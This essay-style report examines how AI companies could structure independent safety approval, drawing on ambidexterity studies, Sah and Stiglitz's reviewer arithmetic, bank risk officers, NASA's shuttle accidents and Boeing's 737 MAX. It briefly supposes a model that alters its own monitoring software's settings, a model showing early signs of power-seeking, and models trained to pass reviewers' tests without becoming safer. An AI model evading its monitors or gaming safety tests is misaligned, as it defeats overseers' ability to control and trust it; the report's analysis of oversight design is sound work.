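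Ambidexterity looks less impressive when many studies are pooled. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013), a meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues, found stronger effects in studies that relied on people's perceptions of performance, and in studies that measured everything at one time, which can't easily show what caused what. *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019) reports that the meta-analysis found a corrected correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance, which accounts for less than half of 1% of the differences in performance between organisations. Ambidexterity may still matter a great deal to some of them.

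A later meta-analysis, *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019), addresses structure more directly. It combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations and found that separation helps firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology industries, but that service firms do better without it. A frontier developer works in high technology and mostly sells a service, so it is unclear which finding applies.

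### What makes separation work

If separate units do help, the links between them may be the reason. *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues, 2009) surveyed executive directors about how far their firms separated their activities and how they connected them. The survey went to 4,000 randomly chosen firms, and 452 directors replied. A year later, the researchers asked the same directors how much their firms were improving existing products and introducing new ones. They got complete answers from 230 firms.

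A firm one standard deviation higher on separation scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on the two kinds of innovation combined, other things being equal. When the researchers took four kinds of connection into account, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

| Connection | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Formal links between units | Joint teams, temporary workgroups, job rotation | 0.15 |
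| Close relations among senior managers | Managers get along and support each other | 0.15 |
| Informal contact among staff | People feel free to call another department | 0.17 |
| Shared pay for senior managers | Bonuses depend on the whole firm's results | 0.06 (not significant) |

Jansen and colleagues concluded that separation works through formal links and close relations among senior leaders. Informal contact was also associated with more innovation, but firms with more separation didn't have significantly more informal contact.

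The researchers found no significant difference in the effect of separation between firms with many links and firms with few, so the results don't quite show that separation fails without links. Perhaps firms that divide their work also tend to build links, and the links produce much of the benefit. The figures also come from one executive per firm, who answered both times, although smaller surveys of other managers mostly agreed with them.

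The formal links are the easiest part for an AI company to copy. A joint workgroup could design tests before training starts, and a named reviewer could attend the research team's meetings. In the earlier example of a model that changes the settings of its monitoring software, the researcher who noticed the change would then have someone to tell that week.

### Why a safety approver is different

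The units in these studies all had ways to make money for the firm. *USA Today*'s print and online editors could both gain from sharing a story, and a sensible president could persuade them of this. A safety approver, by contrast, is useful partly because it can stop a launch that everyone else wants. More cooperation won't always resolve the conflict between the approver and the rest of the company, and may sometimes only hide it.

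The studies also measured success in ways that ignore the value of a refusal. If a reviewer had correctly stopped a dangerous product, O'Reilly and Tushman would probably have counted it as a failed innovation. Jansen and colleagues asked whether firms sold products that were completely new to them, but didn't ask about products the firms were right to hold back. These results therefore can't show whether a separate unit is better at deciding what to refuse.

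Safety approval could fall on either side of March's distinction between exploration and exploitation. A sign-off resembles the choice and selection that March listed under exploitation. However, the reward for a good refusal is an avoided accident, which is uncertain and far off, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. This makes it more like the reward for exploration. March's argument would then imply that a team responsible for both launching and checking will gradually check less, because each launch brings quick rewards and most checks find nothing.

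This argument for a separate safety unit is better than any in the innovation surveys, but it extends March's theory in a way that none of these studies tested. It supports giving safety staff their own time and budget, which managers can't quietly move to the next launch, but it doesn't show that those staff need a veto.

March's second model suggests that the incentives should differ too. When many firms compete for first place, a firm can improve its chances by making its results more variable, even if they become slightly worse on average. Weaker firms have reason to gamble, which pushes stronger ones to do the same. Variability hurts a firm that is trying to avoid last place. A research unit that wants the best model in the industry may therefore favour risks that a reviewer concerned with the worst outcome should reject. The size of the effect depends on the number of rivals, and there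 is no effect with only one. Finishing last in a market is also much milder than the harms a safety reviewer considers.

Some methods that successfully joined units would weaken a safety approver. Curley's common bonus rewarded executives for company-wide growth. Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker that O'Reilly and Tushman also studied, rewarded managers mainly for overall company results. A safety reviewer paid this way could lose money by refusing a launch. Since Jansen and colleagues found no significant benefit from shared pay, a company probably gives up little coordination by leaving reviewers out of it.

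Both companies also removed executives who opposed the new strategy, and O'Reilly and Tushman treat resistance at the top as intolerable. That may be good advice for launching a website, but an AI company that dismisses senior people for resisting its plans loses those most likely to refuse a dangerous launch, and everyone who stays learns that resisting can get them dismissed.

For similar reasons, close relations among senior managers have both benefits and drawbacks. Jansen and colleagues measured them partly with the statement that members of the senior team are quick to defend each other from outside criticism. Such managers will probably share staff and information generously, but they may also find it hard to tell the head of research that a model isn't ready, or to side with an outside evaluator who thinks so.

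Part of the case for putting someone senior in charge of both units still holds, because someone has to settle disputes over staff, computing time and launch dates. At Ciba Vision, the leaders of all the breakthrough projects reported to one vice president, who knew the old business well and settled conflicts between it and the new units. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to put research and safety under one executive is similar in form. But Ciba Vision's vice president was weighing two ways for the company to earn money. An executive weighing a launch against a possible disaster will see the benefits of launching much sooner than any harm from taking the risk, and may never see that harm.

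A frontier developer could keep this link and still keep safety approval independent. The executive would be accountable for harm from a model as well as for its success, and could reverse a reviewer's refusal only on the record. The research team's managers would have no say in the reviewer's pay or promotion.

Rotating staff between the units needs more care, because a reviewer who expects to return to a research team has a reason to go easy on it. Hiring some reviewers from outside would reduce this problem and still bring in the new beliefs that helped March's simulated organisations.

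Premise 2 therefore supports protecting safety work from the pressures of research, but the evidence on links is a reason not to isolate it from research entirely. Premise 3 concerns whether a separate approver would also make better decisions.

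## How the number and order of approvers changes the mistakes made

Premise 3 holds that a second approver prevents enough harm to justify the good projects lost as a result. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the basic arithmetic of this tradeoff in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They mainly compared market economies with bureaucratic ones, but noted that the same reasoning applies inside large companies.

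### Two reviewers, two rules

Reviewers in the model sometimes approve bad projects (errors of commission) and sometimes reject good ones (errors of omission). If a reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, and a second, equally good reviewer must also approve it, the project goes ahead with probability p². Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy.

In a polyarchy, either of two reviewers can approve a project alone. If each independently approves it with probability p, both reject it with probability (1 − p)², so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)². When p is 50%, the project has a 75% chance of going ahead, compared with 25% in a hierarchy, where both must approve it.

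Requiring two reviewers to agree (a hierarchy) makes both good and bad projects less likely to be approved. Compared with a single reviewer, a hierarchy therefore approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Letting either reviewer approve a project alone (a polyarchy) has the opposite effect.

Suppose an AI company's researchers submit 100 proposals, 90 safe and 10 unsafe. Each reviewer approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. The table gives average results, so some are fractions.

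| Rule | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 81 | 2 |
| Both must approve | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| Either may approve | 89.1 | 3.6 |

Requiring a second approval stops four fifths of the unsafe proposals that got past the first reviewer, but it also stops 8.1 safe ones. About five in six of the second reviewer's refusals are therefore mistaken, compared with about half of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer is just as skilled, but the first has already removed most of the unsafe proposals. An executive who looked only at the second reviewer's refusals might well decide that the second check was a waste of time.

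### How the cost of each mistake decides the rule

In this example, requiring a second approval prevents 1.6 unsafe approvals but blocks 8.1 safe ones, about five for each unsafe one. The requirement is worth having if approving an unsafe proposal does more than about five times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. Otherwise, the company does better if either reviewer can approve a proposal alone. Having a single reviewer is best only if the company would save enough by doing fewer reviews.

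Sah and Stiglitz suggest looking at the proposals on which the reviewers disagree, since the choice of rule affects only those. On average, the reviewers would disagree on 16.2 safe proposals and 3.2 unsafe ones. A hierarchy rejects all of these and a polyarchy accepts them all, so the company needs to know whether they are worth approving as a group.

The break-even point depends on how common unsafe proposals are and how accurate the reviewers are. If a is the share of proposals that are safe, and a reviewer approves safe ones with probability s and unsafe ones with probability u, the harm of an unsafe approval must exceed the benefit of a safe one by a factor of

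a × s(1 − s) ÷ [(1 − a) × u(1 − u)]

With the numbers above, the ratio is 0.081 ÷ 0.016, or about 5. If only one proposal in 100 were unsafe, it would be about 56. A second approval is therefore harder to justify when unsafe proposals are rare, as with minor updates to a model well below every danger threshold.

A small training experiment that researchers can stop at any time might waste some computing time if it goes wrong. That loss could be less than the benefit of a good experiment, so it makes sense to let any one of several research leaders approve it. This gives an unusual idea several chances of approval.

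A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. If the harm from a dangerous release could be thousands of times the benefit of an ordinary one, the company should require several approvals. It should apply the same rule to an experiment that could do irreversible harm.

### Adding a third or fourth approver

Each further approval removes fewer unsafe proposals, because fewer are left, but it still rejects a tenth of the safe ones.

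| Approvals required | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | How many times the benefit the harm must be to justify the last approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 0.08 | 23 |
| 4 | 59.0 | 0.016 | 103 |

A company can also have three reviewers and require any two to approve. In the example, this approves 87.5 safe proposals and 1.04 unsafe ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how many reviewers to have and how many of them must approve, weighing both kinds of error against the cost of more reviewing. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not the best choice.

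Under the two-out-of-three rule, however, two research leaders who want to launch can always outvote the safety reviewer. The arithmetic assumes that all three reviewers are equally honest in trying to find out whether the model is safe. A company that can't assume this may need to give the safety reviewer a veto, even though it will then reject more safe proposals.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

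All these figures assume that the reviewers' judgements are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake about a proposal doesn't make the other more likely to make it too. If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, requiring both approvals lets through 76.95 safe proposals and 1.2 unsafe ones, which is three times as many unsafe proposals as with independent reviewers.

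Copying halves both the number of safe proposals that the second approval blocks and the number of unsafe ones it stops. The ratio between the two is still about five to one, but the company gets half the protection while it pays for the same number of reviews and probably waits about as long for them.

A shared blind spot can be worse. Suppose both reviewers use a test that misses the same two unsafe proposals, but they wrongly reject safe ones independently of each other. The company would approve 72.9 safe proposals and both unsafe ones, so adding the second reviewer would block 8.1 safe proposals without stopping either unsafe one. A third or fourth reviewer who used the same test would only block more safe proposals.

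An AI company could reduce copying by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the other's. In the example, this requires 200 reviews instead of 183, because the second reviewer no longer skips the 17 proposals the first rejected. Avoiding a shared blind spot takes more work, since the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as tests the research team didn't design.

Close links between research and safety units make both problems more likely, so a safety reviewer should record a first opinion before discussing a model with the researchers.

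### Who should go first

If the judgements are independent, the order of two required approvals affects the amount of work but not which proposals get through. The first reviewer in the example examines all 100 proposals and the second only 83, so a company would normally put a cheap automated test before an expensive panel of experts.

Sah and Stiglitz note that a careful first stage costs more because it must screen every project, while a careless one may throw out good projects that nobody looks at again. In safety testing, a crude first test that rejects too many models wastes good ones. A test that approves too many is less worrying if the panel examines every model that passes, but not if it treats a pass as evidence of safety.

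Order matters more when people influence each other. If the head of research has already approved a launch, the safety reviewer knows that refusing means contradicting a senior colleague. A company could reduce this pressure by getting the safety verdict first or collecting both verdicts at the same time.

Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring two approvals is equivalent to letting a project proceed unless either reviewer vetoes it, as long as coordination takes no effort. In practice, a reviewer cannot veto a launch they never hear about.

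### Evidence from mutual funds

The first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model used mutual funds. American funds have to disclose their holdings every quarter, so researchers can see which stocks each fund bought and which it passed over. Most organisations, by contrast, keep no record of the good projects they turned down.

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined 153,457 decisions to buy stocks by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Of these funds, 324 had one manager, 233 had several managers who all had to agree, and 52 had several managers who could each buy stocks independently. Csaszar classified the funds using descriptions by the research company Morningstar. If a description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they all had to agree.

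Csaszar counted an error of commission when a fund bought a stock that then did worse than the average stock it might have bought, and an error of omission when a fund passed over a stock that did better than that average. To compare funds that chose from different stocks, he measured each fund's errors against those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks available to that fund.

The results matched the model. Funds whose managers could buy independently bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 at funds whose managers had to agree. They also scored 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations lower on errors of omission and 0.15 to 0.18 higher on errors of commission, depending on which other differences between funds Csaszar took into account. Funds with one manager fell in between, though they didn't differ significantly from those whose managers had to agree.

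The total amount of error was about the same under all three structures, and no better than picking stocks at random. Missing a dollar of profit costs a fund as much as losing a dollar, so the fund gains nothing by exchanging one kind of error for the other. An AI company could gain a lot from the same exchange if dangerous launches do far more harm than missed ones.

The effects were small, and structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error. Csaszar expected larger effects in settings less random than the stock market. The funds had chosen their own structures and rarely changed them, so Csaszar couldn't compare the same fund before and after a change.

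Structure had no significant effect on errors in selling. Fund managers told Csaszar that they think carefully about what to buy but often sell semi-automatically, for instance when a price falls to a preset level. The number of approvers may therefore matter only where people use their judgement. If two people at an AI company check that the same test score is below the same cut-off, the second check adds little except protection against misreading the score.

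### Two ways to fail at NASA

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied similar reasoning to NASA, whose errors can kill people. NASA can launch a shuttle that will fail, or hold back one that would have flown safely. Heimann extended Martin Landau's work on redundancy, the use of several units to do the same job, to cover both kinds of error. Heimann then used this theory to examine NASA's behaviour before and after the shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986.

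Redundancy can make an organisation either more or less cautious. Adding a second office makes a disaster less likely if that office can stop a launch, and an unnecessary delay less likely if it can authorise one by itself. Heimann's work applies the theory to one agency and can't provide error rates comparable to Csaszar's.

Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Politicians expected both agencies to avoid major accidents without holding up important technology. The book pays particular attention to new AIDS treatments, where errors of omission can also kill patients by delaying a drug that works. Refusing to release a safe AI model that would speed up medical research could cause similar harm.

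Organisations that manage dangerous technologies can also fail repeatedly, which Heimann (2005), in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, calls "cycles of failure". The worked example suggests one way this could happen. After a series of successful launches, managers mostly see the second reviewer's mistaken refusals, so they weaken the check and make the next accident more likely. According to the National Academies, several of NASA's safety and quality-assurance organisations lost capacity or were reorganised once the agency declared the shuttle operational.

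### Reviewers who relax because someone else will check

People may take less care if they know a colleague will look at the same proposal. Suppose two reviewers each become more lenient and approve 95% of safe proposals and 45% of unsafe ones. Requiring both approvals would then let through about 81 safe proposals and 2 unsafe ones, the same as one reviewer with the original standards, but would take nearly twice the work.

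When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy set a lower bar because they knew that someone else would check each project. Reviewers in a polyarchy set a higher one because nobody would check their approvals and some of the projects they saw had already been rejected elsewhere. Sah and Stiglitz could then no longer be sure that a hierarchy would reject more bad projects than a polyarchy.

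In one version of the model, where bad projects are common, the best hierarchy has one very lenient reviewer and one very strict one. The lenient reviewer approves every good project, and the strict one rejects every bad project along with many good ones, so the strict reviewer in effect decides alone.

A lower bar isn't necessarily a problem if the reviewers share the organisation's goals, as they do in this part of the model, because they are adjusting their standards to get the best overall result. It is more worrying if they have different goals or leave the hard work to each other.

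*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models officials who choose how much effort to make and may disagree with the politician they work for. Having several officials can help the politician if none of them shares the politician's goals. It helps less if even one has similar goals, and several officials may then achieve less than one would alone, because each can benefit from the others' efforts. By this reasoning, an AI company that already has a committed safety reviewer could weaken that person's work by adding others who share the responsibility.

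Ting's results and Sah and Stiglitz's are theoretical and don't measure how much real reviewers relax. A company could measure this by occasionally submitting a model with a known fault and recording how often each reviewer finds it. It could also make each reviewer responsible for a different question, such as whether the tests were thorough or whether the safeguards work, so that nobody can assume a colleague has checked it.

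### Researchers who change what they submit

The basic model also assumes that the rules don't affect which projects are submitted. But if researchers know that a reviewer will look for a particular danger, they may fix it first. Suppose they made five of the ten unsafe proposals safe before submitting them. A single reviewer would then approve 85.5 safe proposals and only 1 unsafe one. This prevents fewer unsafe approvals than adding a second reviewer would, but it increases the number of safe proposals approved, which a second reviewer would reduce.

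Reviewers can encourage this by asking for changes instead of saying yes or no. Csaszar mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. If each reviewer independently approved 90% of good proposals, about 1.5% of them would pass all 40 reviews. The company could hardly have worked that way, so its reviewers probably influenced one another or sent proposals back for improvement.

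Stricter review may also discourage people from proposing anything. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy would have to offer larger rewards for accepted projects to get the same effort from inventors, because each project is less likely to be accepted. Larger rewards for getting a model approved would also give researchers more reason to play down its problems. They might train the model to do well on the reviewer's tests without making it safer, and the reviewer would then approve more than 20% of unsafe proposals.

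Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unsafe model is approved. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, no reviewer sees the same project twice, but a research team can resubmit a rejected AI model or take it to a different reviewer. If a single reviewer has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model each time, the chance of approval over three independent attempts is 49%. If two reviewers must agree, the chance is 4% per attempt and about 12% over three. A company should therefore send a rejected model back to the same reviewers, with their earlier reasons and a record of what has changed.

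Premise 3 is most convincing for a small number of irreversible decisions, and only if the second approver uses different evidence and can't be outvoted by people who want to launch. For cheap experiments that researchers can easily stop, the same arithmetic supports giving several people the power to approve them.

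## What makes a safety reviewer independent: banks, spaceflight and aircraft

Premise 4 is that a company can make its safety reviewer independent in practice as well as on the organisation chart. Banks, NASA and the aircraft maker Boeing have all relied on staff whose job was to check their colleagues' work. Their experience suggests that this independence is possible, but that it fails easily, and often without anyone noticing. In the worst failures, a safety office existed and its staff attended the right meetings, but they lacked the money, information or job security to disagree with the people they were checking.

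### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines of defence" model. Operating managers run the business and manage the risks it creates. Risk and compliance staff advise those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups' work and report to the board of directors.

The three lines of defense model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began to recommend it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries. Of those who knew the model, 75% said their organisation followed it.

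At an AI company, Schuett would make each research project's leader responsible for its risks, under an executive such as the chief scientific officer. A chief risk officer's team and the company's lawyers would support and challenge the researchers. Schuett advises against giving this job to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But those teams have much of the relevant knowledge, so a new risk team would have to borrow their staff or learn the subject from scratch.

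Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that boards need internal auditors because outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimates of how large each risk is.

Auditors could ask whether the company tests for the right dangerous capabilities, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether staff follow the safety framework. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. As far as Schuett could tell from public information, no frontier developer had an internal audit function.

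*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices, including what to audit. Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including who may approve a release and who can overrule a refusal.

Audits of governance cost the least and stay valid the longest, but a company's committees can look sound while its technical controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures but hadn't fixed known weaknesses in its software. Audits of a model examine the danger directly, but they go out of date fastest because users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

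The company also has to decide who the auditors are. Employees can work inside its secure systems and learn how things are really done, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own company's work impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may hope to sell the company other services, and the company may refuse to show it the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They warn that auditors recruited from a safety team may end up checking controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a waiting period.

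Outside specialists don't always see the evidence for themselves. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions. METR therefore depended on Anthropic for information, even though its reviewers were not Anthropic employees.

Timing is another difficulty. Companies usually audit their highest-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three more could be released before the next audit. They suggest adding shorter reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

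The three lines model doesn't give risk staff or auditors a veto. Operating managers still make the decisions, while everyone else advises, challenges or reports. The model supports independence mainly by adding a second way for information to reach the board, which is useful only if the board acts on it.

### Where the lines blur

The boundary between deciding and advising can be unclear. In Schuett's proposal, a company's lawyers count as operating management if they are responsible for compliance and as risk staff if they only give opinions, but the same lawyer could do both in one week. *Changing banking for good* (2013), by the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, criticised banks for blurring the three lines, according to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors. The institute has an interest here because it represents the auditors and welcomed the recommendation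 to give them a central role.

Schuett reviews several other criticisms of the model. Operating managers have often had incentives to choose profit over safety, and risk staff who work closely with them can pick up their attitudes. Risk staff may also lack the skill to challenge the managers, or not realise that the managers are choosing what to show them. When several groups are in charge of risk, each may leave the work to the others.

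Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But an audit might make managers feel safer whether or not anything has changed. Schuett (2023) also writes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

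### Banks with powerful risk officers

The best statistical evidence concerns the risk staff in banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was in each year from 1994 to 2009.

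| Part of the index | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| The risk officer is an executive officer of the bank | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance | 31% |
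| The risk committee meets more often than the average for other banks | 44% |

They combined the six parts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between banks, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. They then compared the index with "tail risk", defined as a bank's average stock-market loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank lost 4.7% on such days.

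Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the risk management index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. Higher-scoring banks also appeared to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size.

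Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a bank one standard deviation higher on the index had between 5% and 13% lower tail risk the following year. A 13% reduction would cut an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days to about 4.1%. The 13% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it.

#### Did risk management cause the difference?

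A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more standing, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in how banks behaved after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with the worst losses that year had weaker risk management in later years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that banks keep the same attitude to risk for a long time, even after heavy losses.

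A bank's attitude to risk can also change. After a bad year, it might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To account for this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much *other* banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A change in the bank's own attitude can't affect that figure. A higher predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk.

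This method works only if nothing else about banks of that size affected their later risk. That is doubtful, because a 1999 law lifted some limits on what banks could do and probably mattered more to large banks than to small ones. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk management restrains risk-taking and that changing attitudes affect both, and they say the two explanations are very difficult to separate. Their results make a causal effect more likely but don't prove one.

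The index also measures the risk officer's standing better than their independence. It doesn't record whether the officer could block a trade, could go directly to the board, or was protected from dismissal. Companies disclose the pay of only their top five executives, so in about four fifths of cases Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the officer's pay from someone else's.

The quality of the board's oversight accounted for most of the index's link with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis. The other part of the index, the risk officer's relative pay, was linked mainly to higher profits. However, neither part was significantly associated with tail risk in comparisons of each bank with itself over the longer period.

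#### Risk officers who encouraged risk

The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, yet the banking system still came close to collapse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that these appointments helped to increase banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives (financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price).

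The three sociologists suggest two reasons. Risk officers came in aiming to get the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them do that. Other managers may also have become less careful because someone else was now responsible for risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says risk officers saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed.

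These findings don't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, since having a risk officer is only one of the six parts of their index. A bank could appoint a risk officer but give that person little rank and an inactive board committee. But the findings do suggest that a reviewer can fail by adopting the goals of the people under review, which no organisation chart would show. Even a well-paid, senior head of safety who is separate from research at an AI company might come to see the job as helping each launch get as close as possible to the limits in the safety framework, and so provide little protection.

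### NASA's dependent safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

NASA had tried to create an independent safety office before. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an office that reported directly to the head of NASA and had authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up a headquarters office that year but gave it no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. The safety staff at its space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked.

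Congress's auditors warned about this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. By the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from each centre. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. This official ran headquarters' safety review before each launch and also advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety, so the review partly covered the official's own work.

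During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the area where a piece of foam had hit the shuttle. Managers refused because they had already decided that the strike was a maintenance problem. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. They estimated the damage using a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

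Safety staff sat in the groups that discussed the strike but were "largely silent". They lacked the resources and ability to do their own detailed analysis. In a committee, they could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information.

The headquarters safety office, which was outside the shuttle programme, signed the certificate of flight readiness before every launch. Its power to refuse did little by itself to make it independent, because a reviewer who gets all the facts from the programme has little basis for withholding a signature.

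#### Who owns the rules

The Columbia board compared NASA with three organisations that had better records: the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force.

In the Navy programmes, technical experts own the safety requirements, and a manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive one without their approval. The manager has to make a case to the experts, which gives them more power than an ordinary overseer, who has to notice a bad decision and object to it. NASA, by contrast, had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of these had gone ten years without a review.

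The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set standards, grant all waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Flightglobal's Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

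The power to decide what counts as an anomaly would matter at an AI company too. In the earlier example of a model that changes the settings of its monitoring software, research managers might classify the behaviour as a minor bug, much as shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. Under the board's scheme, someone with no launch date to meet would decide how to classify it.

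The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that this structure works. The nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation helped check had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups of launches also had different customers, budgets and rockets. The board also chose these organisations because they had succeeded, and it didn't look for failures among others with the same structure.

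Parts of the board's own report count against separation. At NASA, system safety engineers, who study how hazards arise across a whole vehicle, were so cut off from other engineers that they had little effect on the vehicle's design. In 1996, an outside advisory panel, which Congress had created after the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967, examined a major transfer of shuttle work to a contractor. It concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, a different team found that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel was independent enough to object but apparently didn't see the problem.

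#### What NASA did next

In 2005, NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. The chief engineer acted through senior engineers who had written authority over particular systems. NASA later exercised this authority through the heads of its space centres, who were outside the shuttle programme's chain of command.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam on another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't fight the decision, since the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

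The process was much better than in 2003, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. Two senior people who didn't work for the programme said no, gave their reasons and kept their jobs. Griffin overruled them, but he had to do it openly and take responsibility for the result.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, lets employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests in this work, but Boeing selected, paid and managed them. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such employees itself and they reported directly to it.

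Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020.

The committee found evidence of pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these employees had not passed important information to the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay that could be catastrophic in flight. Several of the employees knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

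The FAA's own staff didn't work for Boeing, but they knew less about the aircraft. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some key FAA officials didn't know this when the agency approved the MAX. Working for a separate organisation also didn't make FAA managers independent. They sided with Boeing against their own specialists in several disputes, including one about protecting the rudder cables from engine debris.

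A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each person whom a maker of large airliners selects for this work, and forbids the company to interfere with them. The FAA took over issuing the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft in 2019 and gave part of that job back to Boeing in 2025.

Boeing also changed these employees' reporting lines. An expert panel required by the new law reported in February 2024, more than five years after the first crash, that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

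### The conditions that recur

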